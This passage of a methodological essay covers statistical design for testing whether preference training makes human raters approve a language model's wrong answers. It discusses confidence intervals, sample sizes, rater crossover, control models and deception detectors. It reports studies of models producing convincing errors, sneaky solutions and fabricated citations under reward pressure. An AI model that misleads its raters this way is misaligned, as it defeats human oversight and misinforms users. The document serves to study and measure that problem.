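For 2 out of 70, the Wilson interval is 0.8% to 9.8%. *Improving interval estimation of binomial proportions* recommends it when the analyst knows nothing about the share in advance. For the empty cell in the 30-item row, the Wilson upper limit is 11.4%, higher than the 9.5% above because a two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

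Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, compared such intervals on simulated tests of language models. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal curve for large samples.) With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval's coverage stayed close to its target even on much smaller tests. The bootstrap also did poorly, although it is otherwise a convenient way to handle questions that share a passage. Resampling cannot put an item into an empty cell, so the bootstrap interval for an empty cell runs from zero to zero.

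Differences between two models have the same problem. In one setting that Gwozdz and Both tested, each model answered all 28 fire safety questions correctly, and the published 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is 0.0 to 0.0. Taken literally, that interval would mean that 28 questions had proved the models exactly equal in accuracy. The paper calls its intervals Newcombe intervals, but the figures match the textbook formula.

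Newcombe's actual method combines the Wilson limits of the two rates. Let $p_1$ be the later model's rate with Wilson limits $l_1$ and $u_1$, let $p_2$ be the earlier model's with limits $l_2$ and $u_2$, and let φ be the correlation between the paired results. The limits for the difference are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{lower} &= p_1 - p_2 - \sqrt{(p_1-l_1)^2 - 2\varphi(p_1-l_1)(u_2-p_2) + (u_2-p_2)^2},\\
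\text{upper} &= p_1 - p_2 + \sqrt{(u_1-p_1)^2 - 2\varphi(u_1-p_1)(p_2-l_2) + (p_2-l_2)^2}.
\end{aligned}
$$

For the 28 fire safety questions, the interval is −12 to +12 points, with φ set to zero because it is undefined when nothing varies. The two methods give closer results when there are more discordant pairs. In the both-correct set of the 200-item table, where 14 verdicts went one way and 4 the other, both give a gain of about 2 to 22 points. Newcombe's method has good alternatives. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* cites simulations in which a method by Tango was among the best for paired differences.

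### How many questions would be enough

Kotawala gives a formula for the number of items a paired comparison needs. For a two-sided test at the 5% level that should detect a net change δ with 80% probability, it is

$$N^* = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = (\text{share of discordant pairs}) - \delta^2.$$

Suppose a developer wants to detect a net 10-point rise in approval on the both-wrong set, and expects 35% of the verdicts there to change in either direction, as in the 200-item table. Then σ² is 0.35 − 0.01 = 0.34, and N* is 7.85 × 0.34 / 0.01, or 267 questions that both models answer wrongly. If such questions make up 41.5% of the test, as in the table, the developer needs a test of about 640 questions.

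Detecting a change of 5 points instead of 10 takes about four times as many items, or roughly 1,090 both-wrong items out of 2,600 questions. The 83 both-wrong items in the 200-item table are enough to detect a change of about 17 points. Comparing the gains for wrong and correct answers takes more questions for a difference of the same size. If the true difference were the 11 points seen in the table, it would take about 775 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it, almost four times as many as the table has.

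Verdicts that change by chance add to σ², so the developer can lower it by averaging several verdicts on each answer. If σ² were 0.19 instead of 0.34, 149 both-wrong items would be enough for the 10-point change, although each would need more raters. Whether to add questions or raters depends on which are harder to get.

A significant result doesn't show that the test was large enough. In Kotawala's example, the pair of models with a gap of 0.46 points had a chi-square p-value of 0.049, but the benchmark had only about half the questions the formula requires for a gap of that size. If the true gap equals the observed one, an equally large set of new questions would give a significant result only about half the time.

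### Merging cells

The simplest remedy for small cells is to combine some of them. The four cells of broken answers in the 200-item table hold 8, 4, 2 and 2 items. Merging them by the rater's final verdict gives 12 errors that raters missed and 4 that they caught. These totals are easier to interpret and may be all a developer needs.

Merging cells can also produce a significant result with no clear meaning. Neither 7:2 (WR↔CA) nor 4:1 (CR↔WA) is significant by itself, but together they make 11:3, with a mid-p value of 0.035. This indicates that approval tended to rise on items where both correctness and verdict changed. However, of the 11 items that gained approval, seven went from wrong to correct and four went from correct to wrong, which are opposite outcomes for users.

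Sixteen cells can be merged in many ways, and an analyst who tries enough of them will probably find one that appears to show an effect. The analyst should therefore write down the merging rule before the verdicts come in. The rule can still depend partly on the data. For example, an analyst might test a pair of opposite cells separately only if they hold at least six items in total, and otherwise report just the four blocks (both correct, both wrong, repaired and broken). This doesn't bias the test, because chance alone would split any given total evenly on average. Basing the rule on the larger of the two counts would bias the test by favoring uneven splits.

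### A prior for the small cells

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a statement of how likely each possible rate is before seeing the data, and updates it with the counts. For shares that add up to one, such as the four cells in a row, the usual prior is the Dirichlet distribution, which works like adding imaginary items to each cell.

For the empty cell in the 30-item CR row, a uniform prior adds one imaginary item to each of the row's four cells. The estimate is then 1/34, or 2.9%, and there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 8.7%. If the developer believes from past projects that such moves are rare, and instead uses a prior of 100 imaginary items with one of them in this cell, the estimate becomes 1/130, or 0.8%, with a 95% limit of 2.3%.

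Both results use the same 30 real items, so the second looks far more reassuring only because of the imaginary ones. Whether the extra confidence is justified depends on how similar the past projects were. Readers therefore need to know the prior, and it helps to see the result under a weaker prior too.

A uniform prior over the whole table assumes that three quarters of questions change state, because twelve of the sixteen cells are off the diagonal. Adding one imaginary item to each cell would nearly double the estimate for WA→CR, from 1/200 to 2/216. A prior with most of its weight on the diagonal is more realistic. A developer could base one on a noise baseline, made by running and judging the earlier model twice.

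In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only Bayesian intervals for paired differences stayed accurate with few questions. These intervals had an advantage because the researchers drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the method used as its prior. When the true accuracies came from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the textbook ones.

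### Oversampling and its weights

A program can mark thousands of answers right or wrong at little cost, but human verdicts are expensive. A developer can therefore identify the mixed questions first and send raters a higher proportion of them than the test contains. This fills the cells for repaired and broken answers. The same method can't fill WR→WA, because nobody knows which wrong answers raters will approve until the raters have judged them.

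Any estimate for the full set of questions then needs weights. Suppose raters judge 50 mixed questions, which stand for 30% of the full set, and 200 stable ones (both models right or both wrong), which stand for 70%. The mixed questions are only 20% of the sample, so each counts as 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 items, and each stable question counts as 0.70/0.80 = 0.875. Unequal weights cost some precision. A common approximation for the factor by which they inflate the variance is

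$$\frac{n\sum w^2}{\left(\sum w\right)^2} = \frac{250 \times 265.6}{250^2} \approx 1.06,$$

so the 250 questions are worth about 235 equally weighted ones.

That loss is small, but this design undersamples the mixed questions, since a random sample of 250 would contain about 75 of them. With 125 of each kind, the weights are 0.6 and 1.4, the factor is 1.16, and the sample estimates an overall figure such as the approval rate about as precisely as a random sample of 216 questions would.

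The same design clearly improves the estimates for rare transitions. If a quarter of the mixed questions are in CA→WA, that cell holds 7.5% of the full set. The standard error of this share is 1.8 points with 50 mixed questions, 1.7 points with a random sample of 250, and 1.2 points with 125 mixed questions. However, the raters judge only 125 stable questions instead of the 175 expected in a random sample. This makes the standard errors within that group about 18% larger, so the design is a poor choice for a developer whose main concern is WR→WA.

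### Searching many cells

The more cells an analyst tests, the more likely one of them is to look significant by chance. At a 5% threshold, six independent tests, one for each pair of opposite cells, would produce at least one false positive up to 26% of the time. Splitting the table by ten subjects makes 60 tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by 60, to 0.00083, and the exact test can't produce a p-value that low with fewer than 12 discordant pairs.

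Tarone proposed a less severe correction in 1990. *Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction* (2014) explains that a test whose lowest possible p-value is above the threshold can never produce a false positive, so the correction doesn't need to count it. Suppose only ten of the 60 pairs of cells hold nine or more items. The analyst can then divide 0.05 by ten instead of 60, because the other 50 tests can't reach the resulting threshold of 0.005. A 9:0 split, with a p-value of 0.0039, passes this threshold but not the stricter one of 0.05/60, or about 0.0008.

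In a simulated example with 50 tests, *Multiple Test Functions and Adjusted p-Values for Test Statistics with Discrete Distributions* (2014) found four significant results with Tarone's method and six with a mid-p version of it. Tarone's method doesn't help much in the 200-item table. It excludes two of the six pairs of opposite cells because each pair holds only five items, too few to reach significance. This raises the threshold from 0.0083 to 0.0125, but the exact p-value for CR and CA is 0.031, which is still above the threshold.

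It is better to plan for the correction in advance. Testing all six pairs raises the number of both-wrong items needed to detect a 10-point change from 267 to about 412, which requires about 990 questions. Naming one main test beforehand avoids this increase.

### No significant change is not the same as no breakage

In the 200-item table, eight answers went from CA to WA and six went from WA to CA, which gives an exact p-value of 0.79. The test compares the two directions, so it shows only that the losses did not outnumber the gains by more than chance would explain. It does not show that no approved correct answers became approved wrong ones after training, since eight did. Some of the eight may be chance flips, which only a noise baseline can reveal.

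Even the true net change could be substantial. The observed net loss is two questions, or 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 2.7. The data are therefore consistent with a true net loss of 4% of all questions, each of them a new error that raters miss.

Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026), in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, argue that a negative result means nothing unless readers are told how large an effect the test could have detected. They compare two ways of giving a chatbot a memory, and put the smallest detectable difference at 9.4 points for 108 questions. That figure appears too low, because it equals 1.96 standard errors, and a true difference of that size would reach significance only about half the time. To have an 80% chance of reaching significance, the true difference would have to be 13.5 points.

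A developer who claims that breakage is negligible has to say in advance how much would matter, and then show that the whole confidence interval is below that limit. Suppose the limit is a net loss of 2 points from CA to WA, and 7% of all questions move between these two cells, as in the 200-item table. Even if the true net change is zero, the developer needs about 1,370 questions for an 80% chance of ruling out a loss that large.

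## What would show that training, rather than something else, won approval for wrong answers?

In the invented 200-item table, 24 wrong answers went from rejected to approved (WR→WA) and 5 went from approved to rejected. That imbalance is far too large for chance to explain, so these raters found the later model's wrong answers more acceptable than the earlier model's. The counts don't show why. The later model may argue better for its mistakes, but it may also write more clearly, make different mistakes, or have had more lenient raters. Even if its answers did become more misleading, something other than the preference reward could be the cause.

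### Four explanations and their patterns

| Explanation | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|
| Clearer writing | CR→CA rises about as much as WR→WA |
| More lenient raters | Approval rises for correct and wrong answers alike, even where the text hasn't changed |
| Less obvious mistakes | Approval rises mainly where the later model makes a different mistake |
| Argument that misleads | Approval rises even where the wrong claim is the same, and correct answers gain less |

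The first pattern depends on what "clearer" means. Polished prose can make any answer sound competent, so wrong answers win more approval along with correct ones. But clearer answers can also be easier to check, which should help raters catch more errors. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model could check. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per solution judged correctness more accurately. In a transition table, answers that are easier to check would raise CR→CA and WA→WR. If CR→CA and WR→WA rise together, polish is the likelier explanation.

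The 200-item table is too small to show that wrong answers gained more than correct ones, so it doesn't rule out polish or leniency.

To check for leniency, a developer can mix a fixed set of answers into every batch. If raters approve more of them in a later batch, the raters have changed. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes one way to build such a set, by altering an answer in steps until it is mostly wrong but perhaps still plausible on the surface. The drop in approval from one step to the next also roughly measures how obvious a mistake is.

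Raters can also become more lenient together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that stressful working conditions change how a person judges, and may do so for many raters at once. They haven't tested this. If they are right, hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't average out the shift. Judging both models' answers in the same weeks, in random order, would at least keep the shift from favoring one model.

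Wen and colleagues assigned answers blind and at random to one pool of raters, so rater leniency is an unlikely explanation for their results. The confidence levels on the reading task are further evidence against it, because raters approved more wrong answers at 100% confidence after the model was trained. On the programming task, the increase was mainly at 75%, one step above "unsure", and slightly more generous raters could more easily produce that change.

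### The same wrong claim or a new one

As with the Belphins, a two-option question has only one wrong answer, so only the argument for it can change. The later model could still offer new evidence, true or false, for that answer.

In free-form answers, the mistake itself can change. Kirchner and colleagues also trained their model in a "sneaky" role, where it earned a reward for wrong solutions that convinced the small checker. In the first round, one solution to a problem about the length of three exams gets several sums wrong, including 45 + 90 = 110. In a later round, a solution to a problem about painting an apartment gets a single division wrong, giving 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the characters buy four gallons of paint instead of three. A hurried rater could easily miss that error even without a persuasive argument.

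Programs are like this too. For four pairs of wrong programs, Wen and colleagues give the share of the full test set that each program passed:

| Pair | Earlier program, rejected | Later program, approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 26.8% |
| 2 | 34.2% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 58.1% | 32.6% |
| 4 | 58.3% | 26.8% |

All four pairs are WR→WA. In the first two, the later program passed more tests, so its mistakes may simply have been less obvious. In the other two it passed fewer, and raters still accepted it. (The researchers picked these pairs as illustrations, so they don't tell us which kind is more common.)

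An analyst can therefore split WR→WA by whether the wrong claim changed. The rest of the both-wrong set needs the same split, or the counts will mislead. Suppose the 83 items divide like this:

| Wrong claim | Items | WR→WA | WA→WR | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same before and after | 50 | 10 | 4 | 6 (12%) |
| Different after | 33 | 14 | 1 | 13 (39%) |

The net gains show that new mistakes did much better with raters than old ones. Splitting only the 24 newly approved answers would hide this, because the counts of 10 and 14 suggest that old and new mistakes mattered about equally. A 12% gain remains among answers whose claim stayed the same, and those are the answers to check for better arguments.

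For multiple-choice questions, a program can sort the answers by comparing the chosen options. For code, it can compare which tests fail, although two programs can fail the same tests for different reasons. Free-form answers need a reader who doesn't know the verdicts.

If an answer makes the same claim before and after training, the reader can also record how the argument for it changed. *Machine Bullshit* counts four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) recommends scoring readability separately from factual support, which would keep an elegant but baseless argument from getting a single middling score.

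### Who judges which answer

If the same person judges both models' answers to a question, their strictness affects both models equally. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (2024) lists this as a benefit of putting the same people through every condition. The drawback is carryover, where the first condition affects the response to the second. A rater who has just read one argument about the Belphins, and searched the story to check it, will be influenced by what they learned when they judge the next argument.

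The usual remedy is a crossover with counterbalanced order. Half the raters, chosen at random, judge the earlier model's answer first, and the other half start with the later model's. Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, show that this works only if carryover is the same in both orders. Let τ be the rise in approval among raters who see only one answer. Let $C_{E \to L}$ be the change in approval of the later model's answer when the rater has already seen the earlier model's, and let $C_{L \to E}$ be the same for the reverse order. If nothing else changes between the two rounds, the second round estimates

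$$\tau_2 = \tau + C_{E \to L} - C_{L \to E}.$$

Suppose fresh raters approve 40% of the earlier model's wrong answers and 60% of the later model's, so τ is 20 points. In the second round, each rater judges the other model's answers. Raters who started with the earlier model's weak argument have become suspicious of the option, and approve only 50% of the later model's answers. Raters who started with the later model's persuasive argument have been convinced by it, and approve 60% of the earlier model's answers. The second round gives a difference of 50 − 60 = −10 points, and averaging the two rounds gives 5 points instead of 20. If seeing the other model's answers first had lowered approval by 10 points in both orders, the second round would have given 50 − 30 = 20 points, which equals τ.

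Carryover of this sort is likely here, because a persuasive argument tends to change what a rater believes. Medical trials often leave time between treatments so that the first can wear off, but a rater may remember a story for weeks. Ho and Min suggest comparing the two rounds' estimates as a rough check, though with few raters, chance can create a difference between the rounds or hide one. The first round can safely be used alone, since each rater has then seen only one answer, but this gives up the benefit of having each person judge both.

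Using different raters for the two answers, as Wen and colleagues did, avoids this carryover but adds noise. As a compromise, each rater can judge both models, but on different questions. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), a study of how people and models solve and grade problems, does something similar with four tasks. It sorts 60 problems into four groups and draws each participant's problems for each task from a different group, so nobody sees a problem twice. Half the participants solve first and half grade first.

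Two groups of questions are enough for a transition table. Half the raters judge the earlier model on group 1 and the later model on group 2, and the other half do the reverse, with the answers shuffled. A lenient rater then raises approval of both models by similar amounts. Each rater sees only one answer to each question, so they can't use what they learned from one answer to judge another to the same question. Some carryover can remain if raters come to recognize a model's style.

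In long studies, the order in which raters see answers can affect the results. In a pilot, Kirchner and colleagues showed ten people solutions from successive rounds of training in order, over about a month. They suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results. For the main study they assigned solutions at random to 75 people, limited each person to four hours, and didn't tell them whether their judgements were right. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) had participants work for about 60 hours each, and balanced the order of the models so that tiredness would affect each model's ratings equally. But those participants could see a reference answer, so their ratings are closer to a gold label than to the verdict of a rater who could be fooled.

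In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned the correct answer after every trial. This feedback makes sense for a study of how trust develops, but in a transition table it would make later verdicts depend on earlier ones. The experiment also shows how practical problems can weaken random assignment. Of the 141 people advised by an AI, 66 had first been assigned a human adviser and were moved only because no partner turned up within three minutes. People who sign up at quiet times may differ from the others, so a study should report such moves.

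### What the control models isolate

Randomly assigning raters can show that the answers changed the verdicts, but a developer has to vary the preference reward to show that it changed the answers.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that the rate of fabricated citations rises from 4.8% in the base model to 56.7% at the final stage of training. The paper doesn't attribute the rise to RLHF, because it compares saved models along a training pipeline in which nobody varied the reward. An ordinary transition table has the same limitation. To test whether the reward caused the change, researchers can train several models from the same earlier one, with the same prompts and number of steps, and change only the reward.

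A model trained on true correctness shows what happens when a convincing mistake earns no more reward than an obvious one. If WR→WA grows under the preference reward but not under this one, the gap between approval and correctness is a plausible cause. Wen and colleagues found a contrast of this kind, although their reading model had no incentive to argue well. Kirchner and colleagues had a similar problem in mathematics. When they trained a model only on correctness, its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately and more slowly.

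The helpful version of their model is a fairer comparison because its reward favored solutions that were both correct and easy to check. It was less accurate than the model trained only on correctness, but people could judge its solutions about as well as they could before training. The sneaky version could serve as the opposite control, showing what the table looks like when the reward explicitly favors convincing errors.

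Training a comparison model for equally long on an unrelated reward helps isolate the effects of further training itself, such as a drift towards longer answers or a new format. The reward needs careful choice, because even rewarding friendliness could affect accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) fine-tuned models on examples instead of using a reward, but its finding suggests that training for tone can also affect content. One option is to shuffle the reward model's scores among the answers, which keeps the same range of rewards but removes their connection to quality. A model trained this way may change less than one with a consistent target, so the developer should report how far each model moved from the earlier one.

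If raters newly accept a net 23% of the wrong answers after preference training and a net 8% after the unrelated training, the 15-point difference is a reasonable estimate of what the preference reward added. The comparison should use only questions that all the models got wrong, and it needs several training runs per reward, because two runs with the same reward can produce different models. With only one run of each, even thousands of questions would show only that those two models differ, and the difference might not recur in the next run.

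The third control keeps the later model's answers and rewrites them in the earlier model's length and style. It tests whether style accounts for the gain in approval. The reverse rewrite is useful too, and together they give a small table, here with invented approval rates for the both-wrong set:

| | Earlier style | Later style |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model's content | 40% | 46% |
| Later model's content | 55% | 63% |

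Changing the content raises approval by 15 to 17 points, and changing the style raises it by 6 to 8. Most of the gain in this example comes from the claims and citations in the later model's answers.

This test only works if the rewrites preserve the content. In *AuthorMix* (2026), a paper on imitating authors' styles, three raters per text judge whether the rewrite fully preserves, partly preserves or substantially changes the original's meaning, and which author's style it matches. The same questions would work here, but raters would also need to check that the rewrite hasn't corrected or removed the mistake. Rewriting some answers in their own style would show whether rewriting alone affects approval.

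Length is hard to separate from content, because a longer argument has more room for evidence. The citation study handled a related problem by comparing a request for citations with a request for a longer answer. The request for citations increased fabrication by 28 points more than the request for length did in the corrected pipeline, and by 13 points more in the preregistered one. If the later model persuades people partly through length, shortening its answers removes part of the effect of training, and this control measures only the persuasion that doesn't depend on length.

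A limited search found no human study from 2025 or 2026 that uses these controls to compare the same wrong answers before and after preference training. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses a method similar to the rewriting control. It trains one model to rewrite another model's fixed solutions so they are easier to check, but leaves human evaluation to future work.

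### An effect on raters is not an intention

A transition table can show that answers misled people, but not that the model meant to mislead them. Wen and colleagues call the result "unintended", which refers to the developers' intentions, not the model's. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that models learn to produce what looks like knowledge because raters reward it. On that account, training can make confident falsehoods more common without any plan to deceive.

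The verdicts alone aren't enough to determine why a model gave the wrong answer in a WR→WA item. The model may have worked out the right answer and argued against it, or it may have had no idea and defended a guess. Guessing is quite possible in the reading experiment, because the training software had cut off most of the story. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky model is a third case, because its instructions explicitly asked for a subtle flaw.

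Evidence about intent has to come from elsewhere. A researcher could ask the model the same question in a neutral setting, to see whether it answers correctly when it doesn't have to defend a choice, or look for signs of deception in its internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried a deception detector on programs from a model deliberately trained to write flawed ones. Given one flawed and one sound program, the detector would rank them correctly 99.3% of the time. On programs from their own preference-trained model, it did little better than chance. This result doesn't settle the question of intent, because a detector built for planted deception may miss other kinds.

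### What to report

A study that claims training won approval for wrong answers should publish:

- The full four-by-four table of counts, both raw and weighted, with the denominator of every percentage. The both-wrong rows should also be split by whether the wrong claim changed.
- How the questions were sampled, with the weight of each item.
- How many raters judged each answer, how the study assigned them, the order in which they saw the answers, what they were told, and any exclusions or reassignments.
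- A baseline from running and judging the same model twice, and the number of training runs for each reward.
- The main comparisons, chosen before anyone sees the verdicts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of faulty automatic rewards, enforced this mechanically, since its software couldn't calculate certain key totals until a person had signed the specification. The study also recalculated its headline figures from the raw logs.
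- One row per verdict, with the question, passage, model, training run, answer, length, gold label, confidence level and an anonymous rater number. With these rows, other researchers can rebuild the table, try a different rule for refusals, or read the 24 answers in WR→WA for themselves.
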